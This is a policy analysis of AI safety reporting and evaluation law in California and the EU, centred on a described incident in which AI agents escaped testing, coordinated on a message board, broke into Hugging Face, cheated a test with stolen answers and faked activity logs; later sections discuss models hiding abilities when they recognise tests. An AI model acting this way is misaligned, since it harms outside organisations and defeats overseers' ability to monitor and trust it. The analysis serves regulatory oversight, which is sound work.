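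Hugging Face published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The company had recorded more than 17,000 actions by an automated attacker but did not know whose model was behind them. The attacker had reached some internal datasets and credentials, though Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models were responsible, including one it had never planned to release. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents had found a message board that agents were using to share information, and 700 joined the attack.

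Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the attack a "warning shot". OpenAI also admitted that in late May one of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board, and the tests resumed.

### Applying the definition

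The laws list four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm.

| Kind of incident | Harm required | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gets into, alters or steals a model's weights | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes about | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Far less damage |
| A developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
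| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

The third category covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, so it does not apply to what happened at OpenAI, although it sounds as if it should. That leaves the deception category. Shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, broke that category into three elements, all of which an incident must satisfy.

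First, the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer. The agents had tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. But they may simply have used every means they could find to solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence of deception grew in late August, when the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

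The deception must also take place "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* read the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought this requirement was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether its models would deceive it or attack a real company. Their reading is better, since the exclusion would otherwise cover almost anything that goes wrong during a test. According to OpenAI's August account, agents also first exchanged messages during a training run in May, before the test that led to the attack.

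The last element, that the incident demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to satisfy, and a court could decide it either way. Arnold and Llerena point out that nearly every improvement in a model's abilities somewhat increases the damage it could do. The attack injured no one and did limited financial harm, so it was far from a catastrophe. However, SB 53 lists a model's escape from its developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and OpenAI said in August that its models might now be capable of "real loss of control".

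Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That conclusion was defensible, given the last element. But he testified 16 days before OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published their full accounts, so the state had ruled out a report before the best evidence about deception was public.

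### A report that comes too late to inform anyone

Arnold and Llerena call the fault in the definition a chicken-and-egg problem. The state wants incident reports because it knows less than developers about what their models do. But a developer must report an incident only if it involved deception and increased the risk of catastrophe, and establishing either may take a long investigation.

Suppose Halden, the invented developer, finds one of its agents on a server the agent had no permission to use. Its engineers will need a month to go through the logs and try to determine whether the agent hid its activity or merely went somewhere nobody had thought to block. SB 53 gives Halden 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, but until the engineers finish, Halden can say it has not discovered one. If the logs are ambiguous, it may never have to tell the state anything.

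Halden also has a reason not to investigate thoroughly. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report depends on a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company benefits from doing a superficial one or none at all. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the duty lowers the expected value of investigating. An engineer who proposes a month of log analysis is asking Halden to spend money on work that might create a legal obligation, so she can expect someone to ask whether it is necessary.

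They suggest several ways to address this. A developer could send a short notice straight away and a full report after dealing with the incident. Less urgent events could go into a periodic report, and the state could let companies combine and anonymise their cases so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. Deception or loss of control would still require a report, as would other unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of a company's safeguards. An agency could adjust the list. Under such a rule, the team that noticed the message board in May would probably have had something to report before the agents reached Hugging Face.

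### How little the report would have said

Even if the attack had met the definition, SB 53 would have produced very little information. According to Arnold and Llerena, the required report contains little more than the date and a brief summary. KQED notes that the report would have gone to the state, not the public. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but a developer whose model did the hacking has no similar duty to the public. Outsiders learned much more from OpenAI's voluntary account than they would have from an SB 53 report.

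Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, still wanted "far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Arnold and Llerena listed missing facts, including how OpenAI had detected the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI's August account answered the second question with its admission about May. As for detection, OpenAI wrote that its own monitoring had raised an alert on 19 July and that it had then notified Hugging Face. California's Attorney General later alleged that OpenAI, by its own account, had learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. A compulsory report with a fixed list of questions should at least have settled how OpenAI found out.

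The independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research left gaps as well. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited it to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had seen irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. They could therefore explain a great deal about the agents but much less about the company, whose behavior a safety law is supposed to change.

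### Why legislators might want a narrow trigger

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". There is a sensible argument for limiting reports. Testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests. If developers had to report every attempt, officials would receive many reports of failed attempts and might overlook a serious incident. During an attack, a developer should also be working to stop it rather than writing reports.

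Legislators may also hesitate to act on thin evidence. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 quotes a warning that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, although waiting could leave society unprepared. This dilemma applies to rules that delay a product or require expensive safeguards, but much less to a reporting rule, because reports give the state better evidence.

The volume of reports also looks manageable. According to the Attorney General, OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An office could read 80 short notices in a week, and the number alone would have been worth knowing. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law can require brief reports on a wide range of events and reserve narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. An exemption for behaviour that a test was deliberately trying to provoke would remove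 most of the useless reports, but it should stop applying once an agent leaves the test environment.

On 23 July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the Hugging Face attack as a reason. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill similarly requires reports on a short list of events, and only when they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It might not have required anyone to report the attack, perhaps because it was drafted before both disclosures.

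Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought it was a strong law. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that none of the companies had met the reporting thresholds when SB 53 passed. A high threshold is less of a problem if models are far below it and officials can lower it as the models improve, but SB 53 left lowering it to the legislature.

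### More incidents and a lawsuit

Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. SB 53 did not require any of these disclosures, so developers do sometimes volunteer this information. But OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had published its own account and gone to the police, and Reuters later connected OpenAI to a May attack on a German website that the company had not made public.

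More incidents were reported over the autumn. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four non-profits against five developers, cites news reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health database and that an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report. These are allegations in a lawsuit to stop the companies' work, but they suggest that such incidents vary widely, and a definition centred on deaths and deception would miss many of them.

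State attorneys general acted without waiting for a report under SB 53. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general led a group of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama opened an investigation later that month. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

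Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The heading of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", that OpenAI had assured the public it tested models under strict control, and that it broke its internal policies. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

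One advantage of these older laws for the state is that a nuisance claim can lead to an order to remove the danger, whereas SB 53 mainly provides for modest fines. But the state used the older laws only after the attack, and it had to investigate to get the sort of facts that a reporting law could have required developers to disclose routinely.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web reports that OpenAI was the first major developer to do so. It wanted the law to cover models during training and testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents and strengthen security throughout development. It used "serious incident" to mean conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

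A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had warned Governor Newsom that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. It had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. Its change of position one month after an embarrassing attack made people suspicious. Business Insider's Pranav Dixit wrote that OpenAI could now describe its unreleased models as frighteningly good at hacking and also take credit for slowing them down.

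In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, argued that requiring developers to monitor models throughout development could create a "moat" that protects OpenAI from competition. A large company can pay for the necessary staff, software and computing power more easily than a new one. OpenAI had made much the same argument in 2025, when it told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often could not.

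SB 53's revenue threshold weakens this argument, because it would exempt a small start-up unless the legislature lowered it or applied the new duties more widely. The immediate burden would fall on OpenAI's large rivals. That would still benefit OpenAI, which had already begun paying for such safeguards and would prefer that its rivals pay too. But if competition discourages safety work, that is also a reason to want a law that makes every large developer bear the same cost. A Google DeepMind employee told Dixit that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down voluntarily.

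The gap in the law existed whatever OpenAI's motives were. Arnold and Llerena had identified it in July, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure on 3 August, and a state official had confirmed a week later that the attack was not reportable. None of them was trying to protect OpenAI from competition. Kimura himself said the new rules might be necessary and also give OpenAI an advantage.

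OpenAI's definition of a serious incident deserves more suspicion than the cost of its proposal. The definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack, but it covers only harm to other organisations. In July, the agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network, which the definition would probably not cover. It would probably also exclude a model that deceived its developer without attacking anyone else. Arnold and Llerena's definition would cover both. If the legislature adopted OpenAI's wording unchanged, it would close the gap that embarrassed the company but let it keep many of its other failures private.

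### What the reporting duty changed

The reporting duty seems to have had no effect on how OpenAI handled the attack. The state did not think the company had to report it, and OpenAI's disclosure followed Hugging Face's. OpenAI changed its practices after the attack and now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models during all training and tests that involve software tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack and the publicity, rather than the reporting duty, led to these expensive changes, which are the kind lawmakers might want from a safety law.

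The state could also have learned of the signs OpenAI saw in May from the confidential summaries of internal risk assessments that SB 53 requires, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned them. If OpenAI had not assessed those signs as a catastrophic risk, it would have had nothing to summarise.

There is no evidence that the duty made OpenAI investigate less, and its August account is unusually detailed. The larger risk comes from the scrutiny that followed its disclosure. Arnold and Llerena predicted that a company that volunteers information would attract more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet, and Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's admission about 80 losses of control against it. That is a legitimate use of evidence, but a lawyer at another developer might conclude that it is safer not to count such events. Compulsory reporting would reduce the disadvantage of disclosing,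 because every developer would have to disclose the same kinds of event.

As for capture, it is still unclear who asked legislators to narrow the definition of a reportable incident in September 2025. At least a public official, rather than OpenAI, announced that the attack fell below the threshold. But OpenAI held nearly all the relevant evidence, and under SB 53 a developer first decides for itself whether it has an incident to report. Bonta's lawsuit is the best evidence that the state can reject a developer's account of its own conduct, though he brought it under California laws that long predate frontier models.

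## The EU Code of Practice: required model evaluations and a standard drafted with industry

OpenAI had already signed the EU Code of Practice when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The code gives developers five days to report a cyberattack by one of their models, even if nobody is injured. The European Union also goes further than California by requiring developers to evaluate their models, usually to let outsiders evaluate them too, and to send the results to a regulator that can impose large fines.

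### Article 55 and the Code

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals mostly with particular uses of AI, but it has separate rules for general-purpose models. The strictest are in Article 55 and apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their most advanced abilities could do harm on a large scale. The developer must evaluate such a model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Article 55 does not specify which evaluations to run or how much risk is acceptable.

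The rules currently cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). That is a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, as CSIS notes, so a developer cannot count on avoiding the rules by training a dangerous model with less compute.

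The detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which the Commission published in July 2025 and which contains ten commitments on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but Article 55 binds every developer it covers. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, which should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty. Other companies have to prove compliance another way. Following the Code is not, however, conclusive evidence that a signatory has obeyed the Act.

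The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list.

A signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Investment banks could also leave the SEC's programme and so escape its supervision, but a developer that leaves the Code remains subject to Article 55 and the same fines.

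### From framework to incident report

A signatory first writes a safety framework. It must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, within five business days of approving the framework. California's officials have no such right. At least once a year after releasing a model, the signatory must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether its staff have followed it.

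The company must then identify risks, including four that every signatory has to consider: loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; the manipulation of large populations or powerful people; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each risk might come about. Anthropic therefore has to cover cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, although it left both out of the latest version of its voluntary policy.

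Next, testers must evaluate the model, trying at least as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as the people likely to misuse it would. They need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power to repeat their tests, and enough time, which Samwald and colleagues put at 20 business days or more for most risks. Part of the testing must be open-ended, because a fixed set of questions reveals only the problems somebody thought to ask about.

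A developer must also have independent outsiders evaluate a new model, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the full process or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. If it found nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. After release, the developer must give suitable outside researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and must not retaliate against those who publish what they find.

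By the time it releases the model, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would lead it to conclude otherwise. The report includes all relevant evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's answers from each test, so that an official can see some of the evidence behind a score. The company can redact only what national security laws require it to. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the launch, and it may let a company acting in good faith send a shorter version first and the rest up to 15 business days later.

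The Code sets deadlines for incidents according to the harm.

| What the model led to | Time to make a first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

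The deadline runs from when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The company has to send updates every four weeks while the case is unresolved and a full analysis within 60 days of resolving it. This largely removes the circularity in California's law, because a developer cannot delay reporting a breach until it knows whether its agent meant to deceive anyone.

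### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The developer decides, but it must do so in advance. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one the model has not yet reached. The developer describes the safeguards each tier requires and justifies the whole arrangement in its framework.

Halden, the invented developer, could set its biological threshold at the point where novices with the model finish three times as many laboratory tasks as novices without it. Its current model only doubles the number, so Halden releases it without further safeguards. No official chose the threshold, but the AI Office can ask why Halden chose three and not two. Halden also has to explain any change to the AI Office, so it cannot quietly raise the threshold to four when its next model triples the number of tasks completed.

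Signatories also promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. This is close to the pause commitment that Anthropic, which is still a signatory, dropped from its own policy in February 2026. Each company defines "acceptable" for itself, which makes the promise easier to keep, but an official can now ask the company to defend its definition.

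The Code is stricter about security. A developer must protect its models against insiders and against at least a team of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. It must keep a register of every copy of an unreleased model's weights and encrypt the weights to a specified standard. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, but it must explain the change. Much like the American meat rules, the Code combines fixed rules with company plans, and it applies the fixed rules to the area officials know best.

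### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

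A package of amendments postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the proposed delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

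Before August, the Commission described technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice" and wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes" when its new powers took effect (European Commission). But on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions about Article 55 for developers of the riskiest models. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies.

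OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily sent documents about their agents' attacks on other organisations, but the AI Office found these documents insufficient and demanded more. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, says its requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Officials wanted to know, for example, whether the companies ran models in environments they could not escape. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could begin that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not fined either company.

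The hardest legal question is whether the Act applies to tests at all. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers the incidents. Mehta thinks the Act imposes some duties during development but largely excludes models that a company never intends to sell. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was never intended for sale. The Code, however, commits signatories to managing risks throughout development, so a company might have breached the Code without breaching the Act.

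The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays in the laboratory, but much less for agents that attack another company. The Commission would probably argue that breaching its systems is no longer just a test. If a court disagreed, the EU would have the same gap as California at the stage when developers know least about their models.

It is also unclear how the EU learned of the attack. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A headline linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act. Both could be true if the notice followed the post. Even a late notice would have been more than California's law produced.

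The AI Office has far fewer people than the companies it supervises. Its unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That might be enough to read a handful of developers' plans closely, but the unit must also run tests, follow up incidents and write to dozens of companies. Lawfare cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the AI Office and held a special meeting on 9 October about losses of control.

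### Who wrote the Code

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, according to the World Internet Conference (2025). The Commission appointed them, and nearly 1,000 participants contributed (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). On paper, this process differs greatly from that of Responsible Care, which the chemical industry wrote for itself.

But participants did not have equal access. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, complained in 2025 that developers had been invited to special workshops with the chairs, while most others were limited to large meetings and written comments. Such workshops can serve a legitimate purpose, since drafters need to ask people who have run evaluations how long they take. But companies can also use them to argue that a costly requirement is impractical, and few others in the room will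 know whether they are right.

Some of the changes between drafts favoured developers. The chairs decided against numerical performance indicators. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they told readers not to expect any in the final version and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Indicators might have let outsiders compare companies, though companies might also have pursued the numbers rather than safety. The same draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the compulsory risks to the optional ones, and civil-society groups objected. The number of safety commitments fell from 16 in that draft to 10 in the final Code, but this is weak evidence that the Code was weakened, because drafters can merge two commitments without dropping either.

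The Code kept independent evaluation, with exceptions. In the survey behind *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 62% to 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that outside audits before release would be effective. Article 55 does not require outside evaluators, so the chairs went further than the Act's text on a point that developers had resisted in America.

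Meta argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Google signed but worried that the rules would slow AI development in Europe. These complaints are some evidence that industry didn't get everything it wanted, but companies might also complain in the hope of weakening the next version.

### How companies influence AI policy

Lobbying over a draft is only one way for companies to influence a law. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about which outcomes would amount to regulatory capture and how industry might bring them about. Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in ten, and control of information in nine. The experts worried mainly about weak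 regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others.

Seventeen interviews can show how influence might work but not how much it changed any particular law. The experts may also have overlooked less visible methods. The study covers the United States, and the Commission had more power over the Code's drafting than most American legislators have over a bill that a governor can veto.

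Later events fit the emphasis on agenda-setting. CSIS found that the most demanding American state bills failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. Anthropic published a proposal for a transparency law while legislators were discussing the main state bills, intending to inform that discussion. But the proposal left out security measures, which every other framework in the CSIS comparison included, so the legislators did not simply copy it.

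Agenda-setting in the Code is clearest in the glossary, which defines "best practice" as whatever developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. The few companies subject to the rule therefore determine what it requires. But the Code often sets a higher standard, the "state of the art", meaning the forefront of research and governance, which outsiders can advance. If a university laboratory invents a better way to detect a model that hides its abilities, a developer cannot defend an old test merely by showing that its competitors still use it.

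The case for involving industry is still strong. A test that gives a model the wrong software tools can miss a dangerous ability, and developers have the most experience with such mistakes. More expertise outside the companies is a better remedy for their influence than excluding them. Wei and colleagues recommend building that expertise, along with independent funding for research and better access to policymakers for civil society.

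### What developers can do to an evaluation

Evaluations can change what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Those companies ran the tests voluntarily. Once a law attaches consequences to the results, developers have more reason to want a particular result, as banks did with their risk models.

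A developer that knows the questions can teach to the test by training a model to refuse them, or by removing the facts they depend on, while leaving the model useful to someone who asks in a different way. The Code counts keeping test material out of training as one sign of a sound evaluation. It is much harder to stop a company from training on material that merely resembles the test.

Rushed testing can have the same effect even when nobody intends to cheat. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 2% of attempts, testers who have time for only ten attempts have an 18% chance of seeing it succeed. With 200 attempts, the chance is 98%. A team that loses most of its testing time to meet a release date may honestly report that it found nothing. The suggested 20 business days should help, but the company still chooses the release date, and the AI Office may not see the report until that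 day.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, as has exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release. Mehta cites research in which advanced models underperformed on evaluations they recognised. Suppose a model tries to evade oversight in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Testers would see the behaviour in only 0.5% of their tests. If the next model recognised 99 out of 100, the measured rate would fall to 0.05%, and the developer could publish a graph showing rapid improvement even though the new model was no safer.

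The Code calls for testers to guard against this kind of deception with the best available techniques, but those may not be good enough. Observing a model in ordinary use is a useful check because the model is less likely to treat the situation as a test. The Code requires such monitoring after release and suggests methods such as reading the model's hidden reasoning, but this monitoring comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

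The exemption from outside evaluation also gives a developer in a hurry an incentive to get low scores, because a new model qualifies only if it scores no higher than an older, accepted model on a set of quick benchmarks. A model that was hiding its abilities might also meet this condition. The Code sets other conditions, including that the company knows of no change that would materially increase the risk, but these depend largely on what the company knows.

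Regulators can reasonably keep requiring evaluations despite these problems, but they should not treat a pass as proof that a model is safe. The EU mostly avoids this mistake by setting no official pass mark and asking for the evidence behind the score.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

The US federal government has no equivalent power to require safety evaluations before release. It became more interested in such evaluations after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release, but the executive order issued in June created only a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government early access.

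The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US federal body, is mainly responsible for the testing. CSIS reports that CAISI made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI focuses on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, according to Mehta, and cannot require companies to report incidents.

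CAISI's early access lets it find problems while the developer still has time to fix them, whereas the AI Office may receive the Model Report on launch day. But CAISI depends on the companies' cooperation, and a company that dislikes its findings can release the model anyway. The AI Office, by contrast, can demand access and order changes. A regulator that had these powers and could insist on seeing a model several weeks before release would be better than either.

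The federal government has power over these companies even though testing is voluntary. On 12 June 2026, it used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. That is a much blunter measure than requiring a test, and it does not establish whether a model is safe for Americans to use.

### Has the Code changed how companies work?

The Hugging Face attack is discouraging evidence about the Code without enforcement, since the Commission could not fine anyone at the time. OpenAI had signed the Code and so had promised to isolate its models, track near misses and treat loss of control as a risk it must assess. Yet it resumed its tests after the warning signs in May, which looks like decoupling.

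Enforcement has since made companies answer questions that they had not fully answered voluntarily. The regulator now knows more, and developers may change how they test as a result. There is no public evidence yet that the AI Office has delayed a release or made a company add a safeguard. Model Reports might reveal this, but the public gets at most a summary of them.

There is also no good evidence that the Code has made safety work worse. The most likely harm would come from the disputed exemption for testing. If developers conclude that the law covers a model only once they sell it, they have a reason to keep their riskiest work inside the company for longer, where outside evaluators would not see it. Writing detailed reports could also leave researchers less time to look for problems, though the random samples and open-ended tests should make it harder to satisfy the AI Office with paperwork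 alone.

As for capture, companies had considerable influence over the Code but did not control it. They can still influence how the AI Office applies it through a taskforce, which signatories set up to promote a consistent reading of the Code and which the AI Office chairs. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite companies to sign the new version. Because companies can decline, the drafters will be tempted to ask only for what companies will accept.

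The Commission has told two of the most important signatories that their explanations were inadequate, which makes it harder to argue that industry has captured the AI Office. A formal investigation would show whether the Commission is also willing to reject their reading of the exemption for testing.

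## California's 2026 turn to independent auditors and state standards

California has no office comparable to the European Commission, which can demand a developer's evidence and have its own staff judge it. Instead, in 2026 the state began to regulate private AI auditors, and in November the governor's office also called for safety standards written by the state. So far only the auditor rules are law, and they don't require any frontier developer to hire an auditor.

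| Date in 2026 | Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | SB 813: by January 2028, the state must publish criteria for designating expert auditors | Law, but developers choose whether to use these auditors |
| 9 September | AB 1405: from January 2029, AI auditors must register and follow independence rules | Law for auditors |
| 18 September | Executive order: state agencies must speed up both laws and seek advice on stronger ones | Binds state agencies |
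| 18 November | *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*: state standards, compulsory verification, emergency shutdowns and a cap on AI that develops its successors | Recommendation |

Governor Newsom called the two statutes the first of their kind in the country, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists Connecticut and Virginia as earlier examples.

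### How SB 813 lost its standards

SB 813 originally offered developers legal protection in exchange for certification. Under the 2025 version, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim rebutted that presumption. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

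Legislators later dropped the shield and proposed a state commission on AI safety. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, as the source of the bill. The commission would have written minimum safety standards and a more demanding "advanced" set. On 24 August, a week before the session ended, amendments removed the commission and the standards. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed the change the next day but still opposed the bill. Its letter does not show who asked for the amendments.

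The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide which auditors qualify as "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether an auditor has the technical expertise to assess an AI model's risks and is not controlled by the company it assesses. The agency must also have a procedure for suspending auditors who do poor work or hide conflicts of interest.

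An audit under SB 813 can help a developer in court. Suppose a criminal uses a model made by Halden, the invented developer, to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues. If Halden's audit followed a standard identified under the law, the court will treat the fact that it was performed as relevant but not conclusive, whatever the audit found. The hospital would presumably ask to see the findings, and bad ones could hurt Halden, so Halden has a reason to commission a narrow audit.

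The Business Software Alliance complained that SB 813 does not explain how a standard becomes "identified". It also feared that companies would feel forced to buy audits in case they were sued, and wanted the law to say that the lack of an audit is not evidence of negligence. The first complaint is right, although the association had just welcomed the removal of provisions for the state to write standards itself, and prefers international ones. The second complaint is about the main reason SB 813 gives developers to hire an auditor. A more serious danger is that judges might accept a certificate from a state-designated auditor even more readily than Edelman found they accepted companies' own procedures in discrimination cases.

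### The register of auditors

AB 1405 regulates anyone who checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. These auditors must register with the Government Operations Agency from 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not audit their own work. The audit team cannot include anyone who was responsible for the matter under audit while working for the company in the previous 12 months, and team members may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit.

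An earlier version also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law has no such rule, so an auditor can accept a job there immediately after finishing a report. This is a weakness, but a longer ban would probably have discouraged some of the few qualified people from becoming auditors.

The audit report must state whether the company followed its internal safety standards, what the auditor did not examine, and where the evidence had gaps. These are good requirements, and the last would have been useful in several of the disputes over frontier models. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to send it to the state or publish it. Auditors designated under SB 813 must report annually to the agency and the legislature on their methods, funding and governance, but these reports need not cover what they found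 in particular models.

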